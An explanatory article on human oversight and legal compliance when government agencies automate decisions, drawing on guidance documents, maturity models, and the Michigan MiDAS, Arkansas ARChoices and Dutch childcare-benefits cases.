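# Human oversight and legal compliance for AI used by government agencies

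## What oversight and legal compliance mean for a government agency

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) and older kinds of software to pay benefits, look for fraud, assess how much care an elderly person needs, screen job applicants and identify people. Automated decision-making means using a computer system to make an official decision about a person or to help an official make one. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop such a system and that make someone accountable for what it does. For a public body, legal compliance means that every decision it issues stays within the law that gives it the power to decide. Oversight and compliance drew wide public attention after agencies in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia relied on automated systems in the 2010s and wrongly accused large numbers of people of fraud or billed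 them for debts they did not owe.

An agency's legal duties attach to the official decision, so it cannot avoid them by choosing a simpler technique that might not count as AI, or by having a member of staff take the final step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the office that investigates complaints against Australian federal agencies, covers everything from programs that calculate a payment using a formula in legislation to machine learning that makes predictions. It also covers systems that only recommend a decision, summarise a file or collect facts for an official to use.

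### One benefit claim and the duties it sets off

A benefits agency may apply only the test set by the legislature, and the claimant has nowhere else to go. A private lender must obey the law on discrimination and personal data, but within those limits it picks its own criteria, and an applicant it turns down can try another lender. Administrative law, the branch of law that governs official decisions, therefore requires more of the agency. It must have legal power to make the decision, follow a fair procedure, give reasons, treat people equally, use personal data lawfully, keep records, and provide a route of appeal. The details vary by country. Several of the examples below are Australian because Australian bodies have written these duties down with automation in mind.

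Rosa, an imaginary claimant, loses a warehouse job and applies for income support. Under the statute, also imaginary, the benefit goes to people with less than $500 of income in the month of the claim, and the head of the department "may" disregard a one-off payment if counting it would cause hardship. Rosa's old employer has just paid her $900 for unused holiday. The agency's system fetches her payroll record from the tax office, compares the $900 with the $500 limit, and sends a refusal the same afternoon.

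An Australian government agency needs legal power both to make a decision and to automate it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to identify both powers. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), written for officials who commission federal bills, requires any new law authorising automation to name a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The law then treats the system's decisions as that person's own. The Office adds that whoever arranges for the system's use will usually also have a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions are ones a person could validly make.

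Rosa's refusal fails that last test. The word "may" gives the department discretion, so someone has to decide on the facts of the case, but the program has no step at which anyone considers hardship. If an official had refused her without considering hardship, she could have the decision overturned in most systems of administrative law. In a real case, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that automatic decisions had cancelled job seekers' income support without any consideration of their circumstances. *Automation*, a notice from the International Ombudsman Institute, says the system had not been updated when the law changed.

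At its simplest, fair procedure means that a person learns the agency's case against her and can answer it before the decision harms her. Rosa could have explained the $900 in one sentence, but nobody asked her, and the online form had no box for holiday pay. An agency can also fail here by sending its question to an online account that the claimant never opens, which is a real risk for people who do not use digital services.

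She then has a right to reasons. Her letter reads "you do not meet the income test", which accurately describes the code's result but doesn't help her understand it. Proper reasons would give the income figure, its source and the rule the agency applied to it. A system that follows written rules can print these if its designers planned for it. A learned model that turns hundreds of inputs into a score may leave the official with no reasons to put in the letter. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to be sure, before they automate a decision, that they can explain it to the individual and to a court or tribunal.

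Suppose next that the system matches records by name, and that the payroll file has dropped Rosa's second surname. Claims that fail to match go to a fraud queue and wait six weeks. People from communities where two surnames are common now wait longer than everyone else, even though no programmer wrote a rule about national origin. Unequal treatment tends to enter automated processes this way, through a technical convenience that burdens one group. Unlike a prejudiced official working file by file, a faulty matching rule affects every file at once.

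The tax office collected the payroll record to tax people, which raises the question of whether it can be used for another purpose. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US federal agencies, sets out privacy principles in its *Artificial Intelligence Governance Toolkit* (2022). Under these principles, an agency needs authority to collect and use personal information, and people should have access to their data and a chance to correct it. If the employer had typed 900 instead of 90, Rosa would need a way to find out and have it corrected.

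An agency may update its program several times before anyone examines a refusal. To defend the decision, it needs records showing which version of the rules ran at the time, what data came in and who, if anyone, approved the result. If a contractor builds and hosts the system, the Commonwealth Ombudsman holds the agency to the same considerations and also expects it to manage the contract.

The last step is the appeal, which takes two forms in Australia, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability* guidance. In a merits review, the reviewer decides whether the decision was the correct or preferable one in the circumstances. In a judicial review, a court decides whether it was lawful. The guidance extends the opportunity to challenge to any administrative action with a legal or similarly significant effect that an AI system has materially influenced, even if an official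 signed the decision. But if the review officer reopens Rosa's file, runs the same program on the same data and accepts the same answer, her case has not really been reviewed. When an official replaces the system's decision with a new one, it may also be unclear whether the claimant can appeal against the replacement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026) raises this question for people preparing a bill.

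If Rosa wins, the agency also learns that it wrongly refused everyone else who received holiday pay that year. A successful appeal against a human caseworker's decision usually corrects only that decision, but an appeal against a program's decision can reveal the same error in many others, most of them affecting people who never appealed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore asks agencies to plan in advance how they will find the scale of an error and repair it proactively.

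### Ways of keeping a person in control

A person watching in the right place might have noticed any of these failures. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. An EDPS checklist (2026) describes intervention as overriding, suspending or disregarding the system's outputs.

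*Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from the New Zealand industry body AI Forum NZ, distinguishes two common forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. For example, a caseworker reads every refusal before the letter goes to the claimant. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. For example, a supervisor notices that refusals have doubled since Monday's update and halts the run. Having a caseworker check each refusal could have saved Rosa's claim, but monitoring probably could not have, because one wrong refusal among thousands does not show up on a chart the way a sudden wave of them would. The guidance also uses a wider term, human in command, for people who shape how an organisation uses a system over time.

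The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) describes how a reviewer can approve an output by scanning it and verifying the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references and any conclusions. For repetitive jobs such as AI-assisted reading of scanned documents, checking a sample may be enough. The procedure is clear and an office could adopt it immediately, but a reviewer could easily follow it and still refuse Rosa, because the name, the date and the $900 are all correct. Only a reviewer who carefully checks the conclusion and knows that the statute contains a hardship clause will see the problem.

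Override is the power of an official to replace the system's output with a different decision, as when the caseworker reads Rosa's payslip, disregards the holiday pay and grants the claim. Having the formal power may not be enough. The EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to use it because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it when the data are complex or specialised.

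That reluctance can become automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it, even when contrary evidence is at hand. A caseworker shows this bias by approving a recommended refusal with the payslip marked "holiday pay" open on the screen. Experiments have measured the effect in radiologists and others. The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, in the north of England, who in 2017 introduced HART, a tool that sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, which seems a little hasty. Officers can rightly agree with a sound recommendation, so frequent agreement would be evidence of bias only if it persisted when the tool was wrong.

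Some decision-makers err in the other direction and reject a system's suggestions on principle. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, calls this aversion bias and warns that human intervention can make outcomes worse as well as better. A caseworker who overrode every refusal because she distrusted computers would help Rosa, but she would also pay people whom the statute excludes.

Automation bias matters legally because a nominally human process is in effect automated if the official accepts whatever appears on the screen. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS advises that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the agency should presume that the system is making the decisions and arrange its oversight accordingly. It also asks designers to help by building systems that can recognise cases that do not fit and pass them to a person. An automated welfare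 system should do this when, for instance, income records conflict with what the claimant declared, which closely matches Rosa's claim. The handover happens only if someone has built it in, and the EDPS lists the belief that systems will give up control by themselves in unusual cases as a common false assumption.

US practitioners have reached a similar view of what a reviewer needs. FedScoop's 2026 commentary *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that a person can satisfy the formal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system, and that somebody must have the power to suspend it. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a brief on public benefits by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, finds little research or guidance on what oversight should look like in practice. Its proposals go beyond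 the review of individual cases and include giving current benefit recipients meaningful input into decisions about AI.

### Maturity models and CNA's first domain

An agency that wants to know how far it has come with all this can turn to a maturity model, a graded checklist for judging how developed an organisation's practices are and what to improve next. The format has its roots in software and process engineering, above all in the Capability Maturity Model Integration developed at Carnegie Mellon University, which ranks an organisation's processes from improvised to continuously improving. CNA (2025), a not-for-profit research organisation that runs the US Navy's Center for Naval Analyses, published a version for government AI in May 2025. It has five domains, and the first, "Productive governance models are established", describes an agency whose AI systems come under robust governance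 and human oversight and comply with all relevant laws. CNA divides it into three subdomains and 14 topics:

| Subdomain | Topics |
|---|---|
| Coordination, strategy, and planning | Participation of individuals inside the organisation; engagement with external stakeholders; plan development; policy and standards development; architecture documentation; organisational structure and process for governance; implementation process |
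| Compliance and accountability | Compliance, reviews, and audits; separation of duties; incident reporting; proficiency standards |
| Appeals and alternative systems | Human oversight of the use of AI outputs; alternative processes; appeals |

Half of the topics concern planning. The four under compliance are familiar from financial control. Separation of duties ordinarily means that the people who build or run a system don't also approve it, and proficiency standards set out what staff must know before they work with it. The third subdomain covers the topics that most directly affect a claimant. CNA puts human oversight there rather than under compliance, alongside appeals and alternative processes (probably ways of doing the job without the AI). This grouping makes sense because all three matter when an output is wrong.

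The domain leaves out some issues in Rosa's claim that other parts of CNA's model cover. Transparency and bias are in the fourth domain, on trustworthy products, and privacy is in the fifth, on safety and security. Legal authority, the issue on which the refusal of her claim failed, is not a separate topic in the list and would have to come up under "compliance, reviews, and audits".

An agency using the model compares its current activities with a set of indicators for each topic and places itself at one of four stages (Developing, Performed, Established, Optimized). It then chooses the stage it wants to reach and plans the steps between. CNA counts 450 such milestones across the model and publishes a sample result, in which an agency rates its data quality as Performed and aims for Established. An agency need not aim for the top stage on every topic. In the sample, the target for one workforce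 topic is the agency's current stage.

*The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023), from a not-for-profit that does research for the US government, describes a related model that rates oversight, compliance and the right to contest an output together, in a dimension called "Responsible, Governable, and Contestable". At level 1, an organisation has no process for any of these. At level 2 it is working on one, and at level 3 governance, compliance and enforcement practices are in place. At level 4 the practices are widespread and routine, with monitoring and reporting, and at level 5 the organisation uses data from its own governance to improve them. The levels measure how widespread and established the procedures are. They reflect whether reviewers catch wrong outputs only indirectly, through whatever data the organisation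 chooses to collect at the upper levels, so an agency could reach a fairly high level even if its caseworkers approved every refusal without reading it.

MITRE's assessment has one multiple-choice question for each of its 20 dimensions and allows only one answer to each. An agency with a strict compliance office but no appeal process would have to choose a single level for both, while CNA's separate topics would show the weakness in appeals. MITRE suggests that assessors might look for a policy identifying decisions that an organisation should never delegate to AI. None of CNA's 14 topic titles mentions such a policy. MITRE covers governance structures, standards and audits in a separate dimension, under strategy and resources.

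GSA's 2020 model gives human oversight and legal compliance the least room. *Operational maturity areas* covers staff, cloud computing, security, software development, data, machine learning and the management of AI projects, and *Organizational maturity areas* grades these on five levels, from "Initial / Ad Hoc" to "Optimized". No area deals with human oversight or appeals, and compliance appears only in passing, as one aim of managing data and products well. The omission fits the model's purpose, since *How We Measure AI Readiness* (2020) presents it as a planning tool for investment strategy, and the *AI Capability Maturity* chapter states that it is "not meant to normatively assess capabilities".

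All three AI maturity models are voluntary, and the agency normally grades itself. In information security, by contrast, US inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to federal agencies, rate each agency on a five-level maturity scale. The *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025), published by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, counts level 4 as effective and requires inspectors general to explain any metric rated below it. The AI models have no comparable outside examiner and no passing level.

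A maturity assessment does not measure legality, even when a demanding examiner carries it out. CNA advertises the result of its self-assessment as "defensible and justifiable for any audience", which may be true for a budget committee. But a court hearing Rosa's case would ask whether the statute allowed the department to refuse her without considering hardship. An Optimized rating for human oversight would not help the department answer that question, and an agency that had never used a maturity model would win if one of its officials had read the payslip and considered hardship.

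## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: notice, hearing and appeal

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million program that could find a claimant guilty of fraud, fine her and start collecting the money before any official had read her file. By the time the agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, it had accused nearly 50,000 people. MiDAS followed "logic trees", branching if-then rules that the agency had written, and did not learn from data. Two contractors later argued in court that automated judgment was a "myth", partly because the software contained no artificial intelligence. Judge David Lawson replied that the claimants had complained about rigid rules deciding their cases, not about artificial intelligence.

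### From a flag to a debt

Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in the December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. Five claimants brought the case, known as *Cahoo* after one of them, against agency officials and the companies that helped build MiDAS.

The process usually began when MiDAS found a discrepancy, such as a gap between the wages an employer had reported and the income a claimant had declared. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. If no answer arrived in time, the claimant was found to have knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some answers on the form also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give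 false information. The penalty depended on intent, but MiDAS had no programming to determine it.

MiDAS then issued three notices. One gave the reason for the overpayment, another accused the claimant of misleading the agency or concealing information, and the last listed the sums due, including a penalty of two to four times the overpaid benefits. She had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and arranged for the state and federal tax authorities to divert her refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

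Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, collected unemployment benefits from March to June 2014. That October, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account about vacation pay for a single week. In February 2015 it posted another about unreported wages from April to June. Cole answered neither and says she never received them. Agency employees had opened both cases, but the program changed each one's status from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds.

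In the second case the agency recorded that Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, though few people's pay is identical to the cent for a whole quarter. Cole attributes the figure to "income spreading", which divides a quarter's wages evenly among its weeks (here $9,534.85 ÷ 13). CSG, a consulting company, had recommended the method for cases in which the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible figures. It can assign wages to weeks when the claimant earned nothing. Someone who earned $9,534.85 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the next seven would appear to have lied seven times. Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaged income.

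The agency calculated Cole's debt in the second case as follows:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits overpaid | 13 weeks × $362 | $4,706 |
| Fraud penalty | 4 × $4,706 | $18,824 |
| Total | | $23,530 |

The court's opinion gives the total as $24,530, apparently because of an addition error. Four-fifths of the debt rested on the finding that Cole had meant to deceive, which was based only on her silence. She says she first learned of the debt when a statement arrived by mail around the summer of 2016. She filed for bankruptcy that October and later signed a judgment admitting fraud, under which the state would accept $7,523.83. Judge Lawson ruled that such an admission could affect her damages but did not defeat her claim that the procedure was unfair.

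### What the state found when it checked

In December 2016 Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, released the results of the state's first review. Staff had re-examined 22,427 findings made by computer and confirmed only 1,462 as fraud, according to Bridge Michigan, which gives an error rate of about 93%. The agency then extended the review to every fraud finding from the period that the claimant had not appealed. It published the results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

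| How the agency first reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These are rates of wrong fraud findings, and they don't show that the claimants owed nothing. The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, it found that the claimant had not earned the reported wages during the weeks claimed. Someone in Cole's position who had made an honest mistake would have owed $4,706 rather than $23,530.

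The agency withdrew 44% of the fraud findings in cases that investigators took part in, which is the more troubling result for anyone who hopes that a human in the loop will be enough. The lower rate doesn't show that investigators halved the errors, because the cases referred to them may have been different to begin with. Judge Lawson's account suggests why investigators didn't catch more errors. Staff who decided fraud cases applied the same logic trees as the program, including the rule that silence meant fraud, so they had little left to judge. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. It proposed that examiners review the system's recommendations but need a manager's approval to disagree, which would have made agreeing easier.

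### What due process required

The US Constitution forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits a person qualifies for as property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out a test for how much process is due. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it (together with the probable value of extra safeguards), and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

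Judge Lawson applied the test to MiDAS in March 2021, in the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The private interest was very large for many claimants, because people without work may depend on benefits for food and housing. As a safeguard, the agency could have added a basic reason for its suspicion to its pre-written questionnaire. That would have cost little, and the state had no legitimate interest in accusing honest people. On the risk of error, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, had relied on an error rate of over 93% when it let the case go ahead in 2019. The claimants had attributed that figure to the state's auditor, but their lawyers later conceded that they had taken it from news articles. The agency's own error rate of 85% supports much the same conclusion about the risk.

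The judge drew the requirements for notice from older cases about people rather than software. The agency must describe the alleged misconduct specifically and notify the person before it takes anything, with enough time for her to answer. It must also send the notice in a way that someone who really wanted to reach her might choose. The MiDAS questionnaire stated only that a "question of eligibility and/or qualification" had arisen. It warned that the agency would decide on the available information if she did not reply, but not that it would treat silence as fraud. The agency's earlier form had explained the accusation and used the word fraud in capitals. Hyon Pak, another of the five, had received and answered that form, and the judge dismissed his claim.

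The claimants did not win outright, because the judge left for trial whether the defective notices had harmed the remaining four. He did so because someone had logged in to Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she could not say whether she had read the documents. Two officials appealed against his refusal to grant them immunity, and the Sixth Circuit returned to the case in 2023. The 2021 opinion is therefore a better guide to what was wrong with the forms than to who was personally liable for them.

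Besides the due process problem, the agency had a problem under Michigan law, which at the time required it to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. The judge observed that a computer program is clearly not a designated representative. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that nobody had acted on his advice. In September 2015 a US Labor Department official warned the agency that an automated system is not allowed to make fraud determinations. The director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. Two months later the Labor Department formally found a violation.

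In a separate class action in the state courts, claimants sought damages for their treatment. A four-justice majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people may sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The majority rejected the agency's argument that the unemployment statute provided such a remedy, because the claimants were suing over the seizure of property without a fair procedure, not contesting a decision about benefits. Three justices dissented. David Viviano, joined by Brian Zahra, thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages, and he warned that a legislative remedy would now count as adequate only if it matched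 what the court would have devised. Elizabeth Clement objected that the majority had replaced an earlier test for such claims without the claimants asking it to, and she would have refused damages under the earlier test.

The court ruled that the claimants could seek damages, assuming for that purpose that their allegations were true, which let the case continue. Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure* (2022) reported that the case could cover as many as 40,000 people. The state settled for $20 million that October.

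### Was the right of appeal enough?

Officials defended MiDAS by saying that anyone accused of fraud could have a full hearing before a judge. US federal agencies must now offer an appeal when they use AI for decisions with serious consequences.

Judges in Michigan rarely upheld the unemployment agency's fraud findings, but few claimants appealed. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reported an audit finding that judges upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals and reversed, modified, dismissed or sent back the rest. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period that ended through an appeal and 62,784 in which the claimant had not sought one, so about 7% went through the appeal process. The agency's own review later reversed roughly 44,000 of the findings that were not appealed, about nine times the number of cases resolved through appeals.

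People had ordinary reasons for not appealing. The agency posted many notices to online accounts, which claimants had little reason to check once their benefits had ended, and it mailed others to old addresses. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. The two court cases show what had happened to four claimants by the time anyone corrected or settled their cases:

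| Claimant | Fraud finding | Appeal | What the state took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Bauserman | December 2014 | On time | Tax refund, June 2015 | Agency voided the finding in September 2015 and returned the money |
| Teddy Broe | July 2014 | April 2015, about eight months late | Tax refunds, May 2015 | Agency first rejected the appeal, then reversed the finding in November 2015 and returned the money |
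| Michelle Davison | October 2014 and January 2015 | Late | 2015 federal tax refund | Won in May 2017 |
| Kristen Mendyk | November 2013 and January 2014 | None mentioned | $5,983.71 from wages and tax refunds, 2014–2016 | Admitted fraud in a settlement, though she maintained that she had made a mistake |

Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund six months later, before it had considered the evidence he had sent. His appeal was in a queue that, according to the audit, passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. In November 2014 the post office returned one of Davison's notices as undeliverable. She gave the agency her new address in December, but it never sent the questionnaire again, and in January it found that she had committed fraud.

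In 2019, the Sixth Circuit rejected the officials' argument that a later remedy was enough. According to the claimants, the agency ended their benefits as soon as MiDAS found fraud, before any hearing. A later remedy may be adequate when a single employee breaks the rules unpredictably, but not when the loss results from the state's established procedure, because the state could have offered a hearing first. The court also rejected the officials' argument that the computer had caused the harm, noting that "MiDAS did not create itself."

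### What Michigan changed

Since August 2015, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information. The legislature later prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agency's settlement of an earlier federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. The agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, write clearer forms, obtain wage records that show which week the pay belongs to, and delay collection while an appeal is pending. Weekly records remove the need for income spreading, and delaying collection would have protected Bauserman's refund. The agency also began refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed on review.

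MiDAS stayed in use. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that a later audit found the agency had calculated penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time over 20 months, partly because it had not programmed the software correctly. These errors may have cost the state $840 million in penalties. In December 2023 the agency was still planning to replace the system.

### Arkansas: a formula without proper public notice

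Arkansas lost in court because of how it had adopted its system. ARChoices, a home-care programme under Medicaid (the public health insurance for people on low incomes), pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people wash, dress and eat. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced their discretion with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups based on their answers to questions about their needs.

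The change cut hours for 47% of participants, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bedridden and fed through a tube, went from 46 hours a week to 35. A federal judge ordered the department to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change. The department's fault resembled Michigan's, but the order covered only her case.

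*Ledgerwood*, a lawsuit in state court, challenged the algorithm's use for everyone it affected. Arkansas agencies must normally publish a notice and let the public comment before adopting a binding rule. The Arkansas Department of Human Services had published a notice, but in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that it did not explain the nature and significance of the change in assessment method, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. People who depended on the nurses' judgment could have read the notice without learning that an algorithm would replace it. The judge barred the department from using the method to allocate anyone's hours until it had properly adopted the rule.

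The department responded with an emergency rule that contained the same method. Judge Griffen blocked the rule and held the department in contempt. The department later adopted a new rule through the proper procedure, and Judge Griffen's court lifted the ban. In April 2019, the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the department's appeal against the ban as moot, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Later that month, the court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two because state law allowed emergency rules of this kind.

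Legal Aid had wanted the state to go back to relying on nurses' judgment. Federal Medicaid officials wrote that they would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The lawsuit gave recipients a proper chance to comment on the rule, but it did not settle whether the algorithm had given people like Jacobs enough care.

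## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: risk scores that reviewers could not explain

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded sums that many of them could not repay. An official examined every application that the computer flagged, a safeguard missing from Michigan's automatic fraud findings, but this did little to protect the families. The scandal, known as the *toeslagenaffaire* (benefits affair), brought down the cabinet in January 2021.

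The Dutch state refunds part of what working or studying parents pay for registered childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the refund at 33.3% for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final entitlement afterwards, so a parent whose income or hours change can owe money without having done anything wrong.

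### How the model chose whom to check

From April 2013 to November 2019 the tax authority ran a "risk classification model" each month before paying out rent and childcare benefits. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, described the childcare version in a July 2020 report. The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and called it self-learning because it kept adding new examples. Training produced a scorecard that gave each of several dozen indicators a value. The program used the scorecard to give each of the month's applications a total between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it scored.

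The regulator found that the 100 highest-scoring applications each month went to officials for a manual check. The tax authority also said that it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8. The monthly 100 cannot account for all the applications selected, because the model selected about 26,000 childcare applications over its 80 months, or roughly 325 a month.

Many indicators had a plausible link to mistakes. They included the distance between home and nursery, the number of children, how much the parent's income had grown since the previous year, and whether the population register had no record linking parent and child. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

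The model also linked all its indicators. For example, it used the number of residents at an address together with the number of children, because two residents might be a single parent with a child or two adults with no child there. In December 2021, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that because of these links it could not say what effect any single indicator had had on the scores over time. For the same reason, nobody can now work out how many points a parent's nationality added.

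The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they also held another passport. Dual nationality was therefore not one of its risk factors, although press accounts often list it as one. The tax authority did use dual nationality in separate fraud searches, and the regulator condemned those searches too.

### From a high score to full repayment

When the model selected an application, the tax authority held back its draft decision and passed the file to an official. The official might check a record without contacting the parent, or might phone, write to ask for documents, or invite the parent to a service desk. For a new application, the authority paid nothing until this review was finished. Parents can rarely afford childcare without the benefit, so even a delay could be serious.

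Sources disagree about whether payments were suspended during the check for families who already received the benefit and had reported a change. Amnesty International writes that selection immediately led to suspension. A government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), states that the old amount continued until the check was over. The official then released the payment, changed the amount or stopped it. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit for 60 to 70% of the selected applications.

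The largest debts came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law. If the childcare contract lacked a signature, or the parents paid their own share late or incompletely, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 96% of this, or €11,520, leaving the parents to pay €480. If they pay only €400, the tax authority can demand the full €11,520 over an €80 shortfall. A wealthy family entitled to a third of the same costs would owe about €4,000 for the same shortfall, so the rule was hardest on the people with the least money. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, so an appeal offered little protection.

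The official could also flag the parent as a fraudster, however small the error. According to Amnesty International, a flagged parent who owed more than €3,000 automatically received the further label "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which nobody verified. The Dutch agency was inferring intent from the size of the debt, much as Michigan's agency had inferred it from a claimant's silence. Parents with the label could not repay in instalments.

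### What the official could and could not see

The official knew that the application had come up for a check and could read what the parent had entered. She could also see the parent's nationality, but not which indicators had produced the score.

An official who did not know why the model had flagged a file could still apply the statute, just as a tax inspector can correctly decide whether a taxpayer owes money in a random audit. But she could not review the risk score itself. If she had known that a score came mainly from the distance to the nursery, she could have asked whether the parent worked nearby and, if so, closed the file. Without that information, the whole application was suspect, and the natural response was to request documents until something turned out to be missing.

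Parents who asked what was wrong with their application, or which evidence was missing, often got no answer either. The hidden score explains only part of this, because an official who had rejected a contract for lacking a signature knew the reason and could have told the parent.

Hiding the indicators also prevented officials from noticing a pattern. An official who saw "not Dutch" contributing to one high score after another might have objected, or at least asked a lawyer. It seems likely that the new examples of "incorrect" applications used to train the model came from these manual checks, though the regulator's description leaves this unclear. If they did, every harsh decision over a technicality would have made the model more likely to select similar families.

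### How much of the harm came from the model

The strict enforcement began before the model was in use. Amnesty International dates it to 2011 and says it does not attribute all the harm to discriminatory profiling. Politico reported one of the scandal's best-known cases in an article archived by the AI Incident Database. Chermaine Leysner, a social work student with three children under six, received a demand in 2012 that came to more than €100,000. She spent nine years dealing with the consequences, including depression and burnout, and separated from her children's father. The model cannot have selected her for that demand, because the tax authority only started using it in 2013.

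Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected for either benefit, about 5,500 were later recognised as victims. By June 2021 the state had already compensated 19,000 parents, so the model had selected fewer than a third of the victims. The others came to the tax authority's attention in other ways, such as through investigations of childminding agencies or checks on families with large benefits.

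The 2024 study tested whether officials had been harsher with people the model selected. Staff who had not handled those cases went through a sample of files, and two professors, one of them a statistician, reviewed the design and results. For childcare benefit, they compared applications chosen by the model with applications chosen simply because the benefit was high:

| | Chosen by the model | Chosen for a high benefit |
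|---|---|---|
| Applications in the sample | 600 | 600 |
| Official wrote to ask for information | 448 | 499 |
| Parent sent no reply or an incomplete one | 221 | 197 |
| Official then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |

Officials sent a reminder to about a third of the people in the model's group who had not replied fully, and to 7% in the other group. They reduced or stopped the benefit of the rest without a reminder. The study found no sign that selection by the model led to harsher treatment. However, its comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable, and it did not examine whether the model's selections or the individual decisions were correct.

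These results reflect badly on the officials and the law, but they do not clear the model, because it influenced who entered a process that treated everyone in much the same way. A government analysis sent to the Tweede Kamer in April 2022 found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those the model selected. It also found that an indicator called "age-BSN", apparently the length of time a person had held a Dutch citizen service number, had a discriminatory effect. Newcomers have recent numbers, so removing the nationality indicator in October 2018 would not have ended the unequal treatment.

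Few people challenged the results. The nearly 93,000 selected applications led to 3,700 formal objections, a rate of about 4%, and 334 court appeals. That objection rate was even lower than the appeal rate for fraud cases in Michigan.

### Findings, fines and compensation

The regulator objected to the tax authority using applicants' nationality for risk selection, but not to it knowing their nationality, which helps to determine who is entitled to the benefit. A citizen of another EU country who is registered with a Dutch municipality can qualify, as can someone from outside the EU with a valid residence permit. Knowing only whether an applicant was Dutch therefore did not establish whether they were entitled. The regulator suggested an indicator that would have established this, namely whether the applicant was Dutch, a registered EU citizen or a permit holder. Since a less intrusive and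 more accurate measure was available, the existing one was unnecessary and discriminatory, and therefore unlawful.

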